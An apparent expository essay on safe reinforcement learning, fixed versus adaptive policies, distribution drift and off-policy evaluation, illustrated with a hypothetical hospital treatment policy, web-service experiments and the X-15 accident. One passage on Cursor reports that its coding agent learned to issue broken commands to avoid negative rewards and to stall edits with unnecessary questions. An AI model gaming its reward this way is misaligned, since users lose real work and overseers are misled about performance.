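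A car braking for an obstacle shows the difference. At 20 metres per second, it stops in about 34 metres if the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is 0.6, and in about 51 metres if it is 0.4. Suppose the data are consistent with any coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8. A policy that brakes 40 metres before the obstacle is safe under the average model but not under every model, so it violates the constraint. A policy that brakes 55 metres before the obstacle satisfies it. On an icy road with a coefficient of 0.2, which is outside this range, the car needs about 102 metres to stop, so the 55-metre policy will hit the obstacle.

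The set F comes partly from data and partly from assumptions. Vignola and colleagues require engineers to supply an upper bound on the error of the initial model. If this bound is too small, F may exclude the true model. The engineers also need at least one policy that is safe under all the initial models, because otherwise the program has no policy it may run. The program can then explore without choosing actions at random. It chooses among the permitted policies, and each one it runs must pass through enough situations where the program's predictions are still uncertain. The new data narrow F, which makes more policies permissible.

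The method cannot check infinitely many models, so it draws a finite sample and applies a slightly stricter limit to each sampled model. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true model, and the stricter limit allows for the remaining difference. For a system described by 45 quantities, with an error bound of 1 on the theorem's scale and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires more than 17 billion models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer are sufficient in practice. A team that uses fewer than the formula requires is relying on experiments, not the proof, for its safety claim.

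The experiments are encouraging but small. In two simulated tasks that involved swinging a pendulum upright, the method stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five repetitions. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The next test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind some tyres. Starting from a policy trained on records of earlier drives, the method earned more reward than that policy over three repetitions and stayed within the limit, while the average-only version had higher costs. The theorem does not cover the car, because it assumes a particular statistical model (a Gaussian process) and the car used a group of neural networks. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. A limit on its expected total allows occasional collisions, and a similar limit on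 a car with passengers would allow occasional injuries.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) aims for a stricter standard, under which every place the program visits must be safe. The program starts from places known to be safe and works outwards. For example, suppose a rover cannot handle slopes above 29 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees from one map cell to the next. If measurements show that a cell's slope is at most 25 degrees, its neighbours are at most 27 and therefore safe. The rover may enter a neighbour if it can also get back. With high probability it never enters an unsafe cell, provided the 2-degree limit is right. If the slope jumps by 6 degrees somewhere, the rover may drive onto a 31-degree slope that it has just judged safe. The method also assumes that the program knows exactly where each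 move leads, so slipping wheels would undermine the guarantee.

In a simulation based on real Martian terrain, the program visited no unsafe cells, while an older method visited one. The program took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, and the older method took 10.73. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for the program and 674 for the older method. But the terrain was a 40-by-40 grid of 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a simple count of safe cells, and the claimed threefold advantage needs an explanation.

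### Starting from a cautious policy

Many organisations already have a policy that is safe but mediocre. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as the backup for a learning program called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then hands over to the backup policy. If the total is below the limit, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

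Suppose the limit is 10 and the run has already cost 4. The program expects a further cost of 3 and adds 2 because it is unsure of its prediction. The total is 9, so the new action goes ahead. In a less familiar situation the program might add 4 for uncertainty, which brings the total to 11, and the cautious policy takes over. (The real calculation gives later costs less weight.)

Between runs, the program trains in a model it has learned from the data. A training run ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the program receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more on its own. An extra reward for visiting uncertain situations leads it to collect data that will reduce later handovers.

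Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every run. They assume that the set of plausible models contains the truth, that the system changes smoothly at a known maximum rate, and that the cautious policy is as safe as its designers believe. A good record in normal service is not sufficient evidence for the last assumption, because the learner may hand over to the cautious policy in a situation that policy would never have reached by itself.

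SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated test tasks, using cautious policies from simulators that deliberately differed from the test environment. It also stayed within the limit when its cautious policy came from 2 million logged steps instead of a simulator. On a real race car, again with 60 decisions a second and three tyres in the way, it roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy during training and stayed within the limit in all five repetitions. However, the test relied on resetting the car to a starting position before each run.

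A simpler method is to switch to a default policy only after a problem appears. Hamadanian and colleagues let a program explore on a simulated web service until response times exceed a threshold. The default policy then takes over and clears the backlog, and the program resumes learning. This limits the damage when problems can be detected early and reversed, as with a queue of requests, but it would not help a drone that is already too close to a wall.

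### Capping the loss against a baseline

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) limits the loss of reward instead of a separate cost. At every step, the program's total reward so far must be at least a set fraction, such as 95%, of what a known baseline policy would have earned.

Suppose the baseline earns 1 per decision and an untried action might earn nothing. The program has to follow the baseline 19 times before it can try the new action, because 19 is 95% of the 20 that the baseline alone would have earned. If the trial earns nothing, the program has to make another 19 baseline decisions before the next trial. If the new action is better than the baseline, the surplus allows further exploration.

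This suits a business that can balance losses against gains, but it limits only the total loss and does not protect individuals. If the hospital counts each flagged patient without an event as a reward of 1, its present policy yields a total reward of 1,600 a year. A 5% cap would allow 80 extra events, which corresponds to 400 untreated patients. The cap also offers little protection against catastrophes, since a program with a large surplus may take one disastrous action and still stay within it.

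### An experiment on web services

*When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts* (Barot and Borkhatariya, 2026) compares unrestricted and restricted exploration on a running system. It studies the settings that protect a web service when another service it depends on slows down or starts to fail. A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests after too many failures, a retry rule resends failed requests, and a *bulkhead* limits the number of simultaneous requests. Teams usually choose these settings once and leave them fixed.

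Once a minute, a learning program chose from a menu of 30 complete configurations, using six measurements such as the error rate and response times. Each run lasted 80 minutes with 50 simulated users. The targets were to answer 99% of requests within 500 milliseconds and to keep errors to 5% or less. Four of the five fault scenarios were "winnable". In the fifth, every request already took 500 milliseconds, so no configuration could succeed.

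The program only observed for the first five minutes, which was short even for this test. In one scenario, the added delay switched on or off every five minutes, so the program hardly had time to observe the system both with and without the delay.

With all 30 configurations available and no limits on exploration, the program did worse than the default configuration in three of the four winnable scenarios, because it kept returning to bad configurations as it explored. In at least one scenario, 16 of the 30 let more than half of all requests fail because their circuit breakers were too strict.

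The researchers then made three changes. They removed configurations with strict breakers, which left 14. They made the program wait 30 minutes before retrying any configuration that scored far below the best one. They also set a minimum score of −2 for any minute. Previously, a single minute in which the service rejected everything scored about −20 and could dominate the average of a whole run.

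With these changes, the program beat the default in all four scenarios. The table shows the average score under the new rules (higher is better) and the share of requests that failed or took more than a second.

| Scenario | Default | Unrestricted exploration | Restricted exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate delay, 4% errors | −2.00; 0.1% failed | +0.44; 0.3% failed | +0.26; 0.1% failed |
| Longer delay, 10% errors | −2.00; 1.0% failed | −1.86; 9.4% failed | −1.82; 5.8% failed |
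| No delay, 30% errors | −2.00; 32.5% failed | −0.85; 31.4% failed | −0.32; 9.4% failed |
| Alternating delay | −0.84; 0.0% failed | −0.76; 8.5% failed | −0.45; 2.3% failed |

The reversal is less clear than it seems, because unrestricted exploration also beats the default in all four scenarios under the new score. Its earlier losses depended on the old score. The new score gives −2 both to any minute that misses the response-time target and to a minute in which every request fails. In the scenario with 10% errors, the default completed 99% of requests, but too slowly, so it received the lowest possible score. A user who would rather wait than see an error message would prefer the default in that scenario and in the one with the alternating delay.

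The comparison between restricted and unrestricted exploration is fairer, since both are scored the same way. Restricted exploration had fewer failed requests in all four scenarios and a higher score in three. It scored lower in the first scenario because it spent time trying all 14 configurations, while the unrestricted program happened to settle on a good one after trying five. A simpler learning program that ignored the six measurements did about as well with the restricted menu. Barot and Borkhatariya conclude that the safeguards matter more than the learning method.

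In an earlier version of the experiment, the controller reported fast responses and error rates of about 0.1% or less, while 94.5% of users' requests failed in one scenario and 97.4% in another. Nobody noticed the problem at first, and it had two main causes. The menu gave the breaker thresholds as fractions, but the software took percentages, so it read 0.50 as half of one percent and cut off traffic at the first error. The controller also took its measurements behind the breaker, so a rejected request counted as an almost instant response and never as an error. The program learned to favour the configurations that rejected the most traffic.

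The researchers found the faults by comparing the controller's figures with those of the program that simulated users. They now make this comparison in every run, measure where the user's request arrives, and read the active settings back from the software after each change.

The study is a preprint, and all its runs used artificial faults on one laptop. The researchers ran the restricted program three times in each winnable scenario but ran each comparison only once. They tested the rule for the shorter menu on the same faults they had derived it from, so it may work less well on others. No one's safety depended on these services, where a failed request delays a user by a few seconds.

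## What a fixed component cannot do when conditions change

A team that decides to fix a policy still has to choose which parts of the system to keep fixed. The hypothetical hospital's software has at least four parts. The input processing converts laboratory results and patient files into numbers for the prediction model, which uses them to estimate each patient's risk. A threshold, say 30%, determines which patients the software flags, and the action rule is to treat every flagged patient. A change to any one of these parts may change which patients the hospital treats, even if the other three stay the same.

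### Choosing what to fix

Suppose the team locks all four parts, and the laboratory then buys a new analyser that reads one blood marker slightly higher. Every patient's estimated risk rises by 3 percentage points, even though the software has not changed. If 500 patients a year would previously have had estimates between 27% and 30%, the software now flags them, and the hospital treats 2,500 patients a year instead of 2,000.

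Input processing that adapts can hide a change in conditions from a fixed component. Some systems compare each measurement with a recent average so that slow changes in a sensor don't matter. If a hospital compared each patient's temperature with the ward's average for the past month, an outbreak that gave most of the ward a fever would gradually disappear from the inputs.

The team can set the threshold as a fixed risk level or a fixed share of patients. Suppose better hygiene halves everyone's risk, and the team refits the model so its estimates are correct again. The rule "flag everyone above 30%" now selects far fewer patients. The rule "flag the top 20%" still selects 2,000 patients, but each treatment prevents half as many events as before. A fixed risk level makes sense if the treatment has serious side effects, and a fixed share makes sense if the hospital has a limited supply of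 the drug.

Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a safety margin wide enough for light traffic may be too narrow for dense traffic. His shield for simulated cars therefore recalculates its risk limit at every step. It divides the remaining risk allowance by the number of steps left, then lowers the result when traffic is dense or changing quickly. Before any adjustment for traffic, an allowance of 10 for 100 steps gives a starting limit of 0.1 per step. If the first 50 steps use 8, the limit drops to 2/50, or 0.04.

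The driving policy never changed. Across four driving tasks, each with four levels of traffic variation, the average collision rate was 0.0822 without the shield and 0.0069 with it. Because the comparison was with no shield, it doesn't show how much the moving limit contributed. A shield with a fixed limit might have prevented most of the same collisions.

### Feedback within a design range

A fixed component can correct many disturbances if it measures the results of its own actions. Suppose a controller keeps the level in a tank steady. Every minute it measures the error, which is the distance from the target level, and adjusts a valve in proportion. The *gain*, K, is the size of the adjustment per centimetre of error, and *b* is the effect of the adjustment on the level. Then

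next error = (1 − bK) × present error.

With K = 0.5 and b = 1, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to 5, then 2.5. If wear halves the valve's effect, the error shrinks to 7.5, then 5.6, so the controller still works, but more slowly. If a stronger pump raises b to 3, the level overshoots and the error goes to −5, then 2.5, but the level still settles. At b = 5, the errors are 10, −15 and 22.5, and they keep growing. This controller works for any b between 0 and 4, so its designers need no learning program as long as the plant stays in that range.

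Feedback also depends on accurate measurement. If the level sensor starts to read 10 centimetres too high, the controller will hold the tank's level 10 centimetres too low and register no error.

The hospital's policy lacks even this kind of correction. It assigns each patient's treatment according to a risk estimated beforehand, and the results of earlier treatments do not affect the next decision.

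### Kinds of drift

Let X stand for a patient's inputs, A for the action (1 if the hospital treats, 0 if not) and Y for the outcome (1 for an adverse event, 0 for none). The probability of any combination of the three at time *t* is a product:

P_t(X, A, Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(A | X) × P_t(Y | X, A).

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor describes which patients arrive, the second who receives treatment, and the third what happens to them. With time 0 as the starting point, each kind of drift is a change in one or more of these factors:

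- *Inputs*: P_t(X) ≠ P_0(X). A new nursing home raises the number of flagged patients from 2,000 to 2,600. Their risk with treatment is still 20%, so the hospital should expect 520 events among them instead of 400.
- *Effects of actions*: P_t(Y=1 | X, A=0) − P_t(Y=1 | X, A=1) changes. The infection becomes partly resistant, and the treatment reduces the risk from 40% to only 32%. Events rise to 640.
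- *Relation between inputs and outcomes*: P_t(Y | X, A=0) ≠ P_0(Y | X, A=0). Better hygiene lowers the untreated risk of flagged patients from 40% to 25%. The treatment still halves it, so events fall to 250.
- *Use of the advice*: P_t(A | X) ≠ P_0(A | X). In the variant where clinicians decide, they follow the advice 70% of the time instead of 90%. Events rise from 440 to 520, if the untreated patients are no different from the others.

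These formulas describe the effect of treatment only if X contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

The categories overlap. Better hygiene changes the relation between inputs and outcomes and also shrinks the treatment's effect from 20 percentage points to 12.5. The hospital must now treat eight patients instead of five to prevent one event. A team that measures the effect as a ratio would find no change, because the treatment still halves the risk.

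Input drift can also harm a prediction model when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose the hospital's model is off by 2 points on average for patients under 85 and by 15 points for older patients, because its training data included few older patients. If the older group grows from 5% to 25% of patients, the average error rises from 2.65 points to 5.25, even though the average error within each group is unchanged.

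The policy's inputs partly determine which kind of drift occurs. Hamadanian and colleagues study a web service that sends a duplicate request to a second server if the first one hasn't answered within a set time. A given time limit may help under one workload and cause congestion under another. If the policy does not receive the workload as an input, the effect of its action seems to change for no reason. Adding the workload as an input turns the change into input drift, and a fixed rule can then use a different time limit for each workload. Similarly, the hospital could test for the resistant strain and adopt the fixed rule "treat flagged patients unless the strain is resistant". Adding inputs works only for changes that somebody has anticipated and can measure.

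### How much fixed models lose

Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, write as FDA scientists that locked models may lose performance over time. They propose a measure that shows how much a model would lose without an update:

potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data).

S is any performance score. If a model scores 0.80 on last year's patients and 0.74 on this year's, the potential is 0.06. The name refers to the improvement an update might achieve.

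Burgon and colleagues tested the measure on X-ray images, with a simulated population that shifted gradually from one source to another over four updates. Each update used images from 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, and they repeated the experiment 25 times. Performance stayed roughly stable when they retrained the whole network at each update, but declined gradually when they retrained only the final layer and froze the others. None of the experiments kept a model completely fixed. Because the shift was simulated, the results do not show how fast conditions change in real hospitals.

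Older clinical data do show changes over real periods. EuroSCORE, a formula for estimating the risk of dying after heart surgery, was based on operations from 1995. For more than 22,000 patients who had surgery in 2010, its logistic regression version predicted that 7.6% would die in hospital, but 3.9% did. The later patients came from more countries, so the gap may not be due to time alone. Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, trained on admissions from 2003, also increasingly overestimated risk over the next nine years, although they ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

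These are losses of *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Their effect on a policy depends on whether its threshold is a rank or a predicted risk. A hospital that treats the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk needs only a good ranking. But if it refuses surgery above a predicted risk of 20%, an error as large as EuroSCORE's would lead it to turn away patients whose real risk was about 10%.

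### The argument against fixing

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They limit this claim to what they call *measurable deployment*, where the program cannot find or represent the best policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after deployment. A program that plays a solved game such as checkers can stop learning because it already plays perfectly.

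They give four sources of change:

- A program's own actions alter its environment. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like.
- The environment changes independently, through seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations.
- People change the goal. The hospital might decide to count side effects as well as infections, which changes the reward even if every probability stays the same.
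- Situations arise that were missing from the training data. Behdin and colleagues consider this inevitable, because the world is more complex than any program that operates in it.

Periodic retraining deals with these changes only at intervals. Performance falls until people notice and retrain the policy, then recovers and starts to fall again, in a sawtooth pattern. Behdin and colleagues sketch this pattern without measurements, but the average loss can be estimated. If performance falls by *r* points a month and retraining every *T* months fully restores it, the average loss is *rT*/2 points. For the hospital, which refits its score each January, that would be 6*r*.

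The real loss is probably larger, because the January refit uses the previous year's files. Those files are six months old on average when the new score goes into use, and eighteen months old when the next one replaces it. If the loss grows steadily with the age of the data, it averages 12r. Refitting more often on shorter periods would reduce this delay, but each refit would use data from fewer patients.

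Behdin and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A program had to swing a rod upright and keep it there by applying one of seven levels of torque. It received the rod's position and speed as inputs, but not the friction. One version kept learning for 250,000 steps without a reset. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

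On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies did as well as the continuing learner once it had mastered the task. On the rusting pendulum, the copies' performance declined because policies from the low-friction period had not learned the larger torques that the stiff joint needed. The continuing learner stayed close to the best possible performance. This pattern held across 30 runs. However, the experiment did not include a fixed policy trained beforehand on a range of frictions, which an engineer who expected rust would use. The pendulum was also simulated, so a falling rod did no damage.

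### Lyft and Cursor

Lyft, a ride-hailing company, makes hundreds of millions of matches between drivers and riders each year. Each match moves a driver to a new place and so affects which matches are possible next. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a matching program, introduced in 2021, that keeps updating its estimates from live results. According to Behdin and colleagues, the program allowed drivers to complete millions more rides a year and increased annual revenue by more than $30 million. Pickup times also improved. Before the full launch, Lyft alternated between matching policies on the live service to compare them.

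The other system is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users rejected far fewer. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

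The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not isolate the benefit of continued learning. Cursor compared its new model with its previous one, and Behdin and colleagues cite no comparison between Lyft's program and a frozen copy of it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better training or a better objective. Cursor's method also resembles very frequent retraining, since Cursor releases a series of versions.

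Both companies can also learn by trial and error more easily than a hospital can. Cursor Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in 1.5 to 2 hours, and a user accepts or ignores a suggestion almost at once. The hospital treats 2,000 flagged patients a year and may wait weeks for each outcome. The companies' mistakes also do far less harm. A bad suggestion wastes a moment and a poor match makes somebody wait longer for a car, so a company can make many such mistakes while its program learns.

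A program can exploit its reward even when feedback is plentiful. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live interactions and releases a new version every five hours. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, the agent learned to produce broken commands because this avoided negative rewards, and to postpone edits by asking unnecessary questions. A flaw in a hospital program's reward could be harder to notice. If another hospital diagnoses a patient's infection, the first hospital may never record it, and the case would count as a success.

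Learning on a live system has other drawbacks. Hamadanian and colleagues note that a program has to explore again when it meets a new workload, and that training on the new workload can make it forget what it learned about earlier ones. In their experiments, a small amount of constant exploration led to poor policies.

### The case for fixing

A fixed component tested in March is still the same component in October, whereas an adaptive one may have changed since it was tested. Burgon and colleagues say the purpose of locking a component is to prevent behaviour that nobody has evaluated.

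Faults are also easier to trace in a fixed component. When a patient receives the wrong treatment, engineers can feed the stored input into the same software and reproduce the decision. With an adaptive component, they first need to recover the exact version that was running, and then find out which data produced that version.

The same advantage applies to changes in measured performance. Burgon and colleagues define a second quantity:

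learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data).

The total change from one period to the next equals learning minus potential. Suppose a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. The new model may be better, or the new patients may be easier to classify, and the total does not show which. If the model is fixed, learning is zero, so the change must come from the data. Engineers can separate the two causes in an adaptive model only if they keep the old versions and retest them.

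Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is no safer, because it will either deteriorate or need human intervention, and both carry risks. This is a good reason to supervise a fixed policy, but it does not show that a learning policy needs less supervision. Their own advice for learning systems includes continual validation and a fallback policy.

### An adaptive controller in the X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that flew from ordinary air to the edge of space. A given movement of its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at high altitude. This effect, which corresponds to *b* in the tank example, varied so much that no single gain suited the whole flight. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot could select the gains. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly and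 lowered it when the oscillation became too large. It therefore constantly tested how close it was to instability, without taking random actions.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews 65 flights with the adaptive controller. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way under almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. But pilot commands and stray signals sometimes reduced the gain at a bad moment, and at other times the gain was too high and the aircraft's movements grew. Pilots generally did not notice failed electronic parts, partly because the controller compensated for them. This compensation helped pilots keep flying but removed a warning of the failure.

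On 15 November 1967, the third aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an onboard experiment whose motor disturbed the electrical system about a minute after launch. Warning lights came on, but ground control kept telling Adams that the flight was going well. The aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller started swinging the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

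The controller was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the forces from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching off the controller when he changed to manual control. NASA (2015) likewise describes several failures that each seemed harmless until they occurred together. The accident therefore shows that an adaptive controller can turn an emergency into a disaster, but not that a fixed one would have saved the aircraft.

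NASA later chose a compromise for its Space Launch System rocket. The main controller has fixed gains, and a simple adaptive part increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested this design on a fighter aircraft that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

### Conditions that favour each side

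The X-15 needed new gains within seconds, so having people retrain a model once a year would have been too slow. Its designers could have used a fixed table that set the gain according to measured air pressure, but this would have required accurate air data and a good knowledge of the aerodynamics. Adaptation is most useful when conditions change faster than people can respond and designers cannot list the changes in advance. It also needs quick and reliable feedback, mistakes small enough to correct, and a tested fallback.

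A fixed component is the better choice when one wrong action can do irreversible harm, when feedback is slow or unreliable, or when a fixed design already covers the expected range of conditions. Someone must also be able to measure any decline in its performance and replace it before the decline becomes serious. Burgon and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, in which a model changes only in separate versions that people can evaluate one at a time.

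The hospital can take this middle course by fixing the action rule and the threshold, and testing each new version of the risk score before using it. But neither frequent refits nor continuous learning would reliably identify drug resistance. If the event rate among treated patients rose from 20% to 32%, the drug might be failing or the patients might be sicker than before. The hospital could not reliably tell which, because it has no untreated flagged patients to compare them with.

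## What the records of a fixed policy can and cannot show

The hospital's records can show that its fixed policy gets worse results than before, but not whether another treatment, or none, would now be better. Keeping the policy fixed makes a change in its results easier to interpret, but it also leaves the hospital without the comparison it needs to explain the change.

### What fixing makes easier

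When a fixed model's performance changes, the cause must lie in its surroundings. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) points out that with an evolving algorithm, an update may instead have damaged the relation between predictions and outcomes. Both warrant an alarm, but a change in the surroundings calls for investigating the wards and the laboratory, and a bad update calls for investigating the software.

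Updating an algorithm also uses data that its monitors need for independent tests. Suppose 100 patients have a true risk of 20% and by bad luck 27 of them suffer an event. If engineers refit the algorithm on these patients, its predicted risk for the group rises to 27%. In a test on the same patients, the prediction then matches the observed rate exactly, although it is 7 percentage points above the true risk.

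Testing the new version only on later patients removes this error but leaves a subtler one. After the unlucky month, patients with a predicted risk of 27% have a real risk of 20%. After an ordinary month, the same prediction might be correct. The real risk behind a given prediction therefore depends on earlier outcomes, but the usual tests for change assume that it doesn't. Feng and colleagues use separate data for updating and monitoring. In one experiment, they used 40% of patients for updating and 60% for monitoring. A fixed model needs no data for updating, so every patient can be used for monitoring.

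Updates can also remove the evidence of a change before anyone notices it, whereas a fixed model keeps making the same error, so the evidence accumulates. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, most runs produced no alarm, because retraining had often corrected the model first. That may be good for the predictions, but if a faulty laboratory instrument caused the change, nobody looks for the fault.

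### Positivity

To compare two actions, an analyst needs records of both. *Positivity* is the condition that every action under evaluation has some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. Let π₀ be the logging policy, which produced the records, and π the target policy, which somebody wants to evaluate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, state the condition as follows, with *a* for an action and *x* for a situation:

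π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0.

The logging policy doesn't need to try everything. It only needs to try, at least occasionally, whatever the target policy would do.

*Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) distinguishes two ways positivity can fail. An action may be impossible in some situation by definition, or its probability may be zero or close to zero in the particular sample. A larger sample can help in the second case but not in the first, as *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* notes for clinical trials. The hospital's policy is an example of the first case, so after ten years the hospital will have records of 20,000 treated flagged patients and no untreated ones.

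The gaps grow quickly when a policy chooses combinations. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives the example of a system that arranges three items in order. Three items have six possible orders, and a fixed rule always shows the same one, so its records contain no data on the other five. An analyst could instead consider each item in each position separately. There are nine such pairs, and the records contain three of them. This reduces the missing share from five sixths to two thirds, but the approach works only if an item's appeal doesn't depend on the items around it.

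### Weighting the records

If positivity holds, an analyst can use the records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. The basic tool is the inverse-probability estimator, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write as

V̂(π) = (1/N) × Σ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] × Rᵢ.

N is the number of records, Σ means a sum over all of them, and Xᵢ, Aᵢ and Rᵢ are the situation, action and reward in record *i*. The fraction in square brackets is the record's weight. If the logging policy rarely took an action that the target policy would always take, each record of that action gets a large weight because it represents many similar cases.

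Suppose the hospital does withhold the treatment at random from 1% of its 2,000 flagged patients, and 8 of the 20 untreated patients suffer an event. The target policy is "treat nobody", and R is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, so a low value is good. A treated patient has a weight of 0/0.99, or 0. An untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.01, or 100. The estimated event rate is therefore

(8 × 100) / 2,000 = 40%.

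This is correct, but one more event among the 20 would have raised it to 45%. The number of untreated patients also varies by chance. If 25 patients had been left untreated and 10 of them had suffered an event, the estimate would have been 50%, although their event rate would still have been 40%. With both sources of chance included, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N corrects for the number of untreated patients (1,000/2,500 = 40%) and reduces the standard error to about 11 points.

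*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* describes very large weights as a warning sign. Analysts often cap them, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. If the hospital capped every weight at 20, the original formula would give (8 × 20)/2,000, or 8%. That estimate is wrong, although it is much more stable than the estimate of 40%.

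Douglas and colleagues show that the accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on the logging policy, even when that policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. In their simulation, a system chose among 10,000 recommendations, and the target policy spread its choices evenly over the best ten. When the logging policy chose uniformly at random, 1,000 records often produced an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. A random recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being one of the ten, so about 37% of such data sets contain none of them, and the estimate is 0. Each record that does contain one has a weight of 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000, so a single success raises the estimate to 1. When the logging policy concentrated on promising recommendations, estimates from 1,000 records were about as accurate as those from 100,000 records of uniform choice.

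### When the probability is zero

If the hospital treats every flagged patient, the weight for an untreated one is 1/0. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) states that inverse-probability estimators then fail "due to division by zero".

The failure is easy to miss because the computer never performs that division. The records contain no untreated flagged patients, and each treated patient has a weight of 0/1. The formula adds 2,000 zeros and returns 0, so it seems that nobody would suffer an event if the hospital stopped treating.

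Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the error equals minus the expected reward of the missing actions, and that collecting more records does not remove it. In the hospital's case, the formula leaves out the 40% risk of untreated patients. If the team instead scores a patient without an event as 1 and a patient with one as 0, the formula still returns 0 for "treat nobody", but 0 is now the worst possible result. The same records therefore make stopping the treatment look better than continuing it under one scoring, and worse under the other. The version that divides by the sum of the weights is safer here because it produces 0/0 and an error message.

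A program that learns from such records can select a bad policy. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a case in which rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unrecorded actions 60% of the time and each of them would earn −1, the formula omits the resulting loss of 0.6 and values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one.

### One set of records, three explanations

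None of this affects the evaluation of the fixed policy itself, because the target and logging policies are the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. The hospital can therefore see that its policy does worse than before. The table gives three explanations for a rise in the event rate from 20% to 32%, each with 2,000 flagged patients a year.

| Situation | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Events recorded | Events if the hospital stopped treating |
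|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40% | 20% | 400 | 800 |
| Patients are sicker | 64% | 32% | 640 | 1,280 |
| Infection is partly resistant | 40% | 32% | 640 | 800 |
| Treatment has become harmful | 25% | 32% | 640 | 500 |

The records of flagged patients are the same in all three cases, but each case needs a different response. The hospital should keep treating if the patients are sicker, look for another drug if the infection is resistant, and stop if the treatment does harm. Other data may help. For example, if events had also become more common among unflagged patients, sicker patients would be the more likely explanation. But that inference depends on a judgement about how the two groups resemble each other, which the records of flagged patients cannot confirm.

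Recorded results can also improve even when a policy no longer helps. If better hygiene lowered the untreated risk to 5% and the drug no longer made a difference, the recorded event rate would fall from 20% to 5%. A monitor that checks only for deterioration would never raise an alarm, and the hospital would keep exposing 2,000 patients a year to the drug's side effects without benefit.

### What assumptions can add

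An analyst who can't run an experiment may still get a partial answer by making an assumption or asking a more modest question. The most cautious approach is to calculate a range of possible values, and *DOLCE* (2025) reviews methods for doing this when records don't cover every action. For "treat nobody", the range is useless because the untreated risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, or between 0 and 2,000 events.

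The range is narrower for a policy that differs only a little from the present one. Suppose the hospital considers withholding treatment from 100 of the flagged patients and treating the other 1,900 as before. At last year's rate, the 1,900 should have 380 events. The 100 can have at most 100, so the total lies between 380 and 480, compared with 400 under the existing policy. If doctors are willing to assume that the treatment never harms anyone, the lower end rises to 400, but they would then be assuming the answer to one of the questions in the table.

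Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways for a learning program to handle actions missing from the records. The program can avoid any action the logging policy never took, estimate the missing rewards from similar cases, or consider only policies that seldom choose unrecorded actions. They found the last option particularly effective. But the hospital mainly wants to know about an action it has no records of, and all three methods either leave that question open or answer it by assumption.

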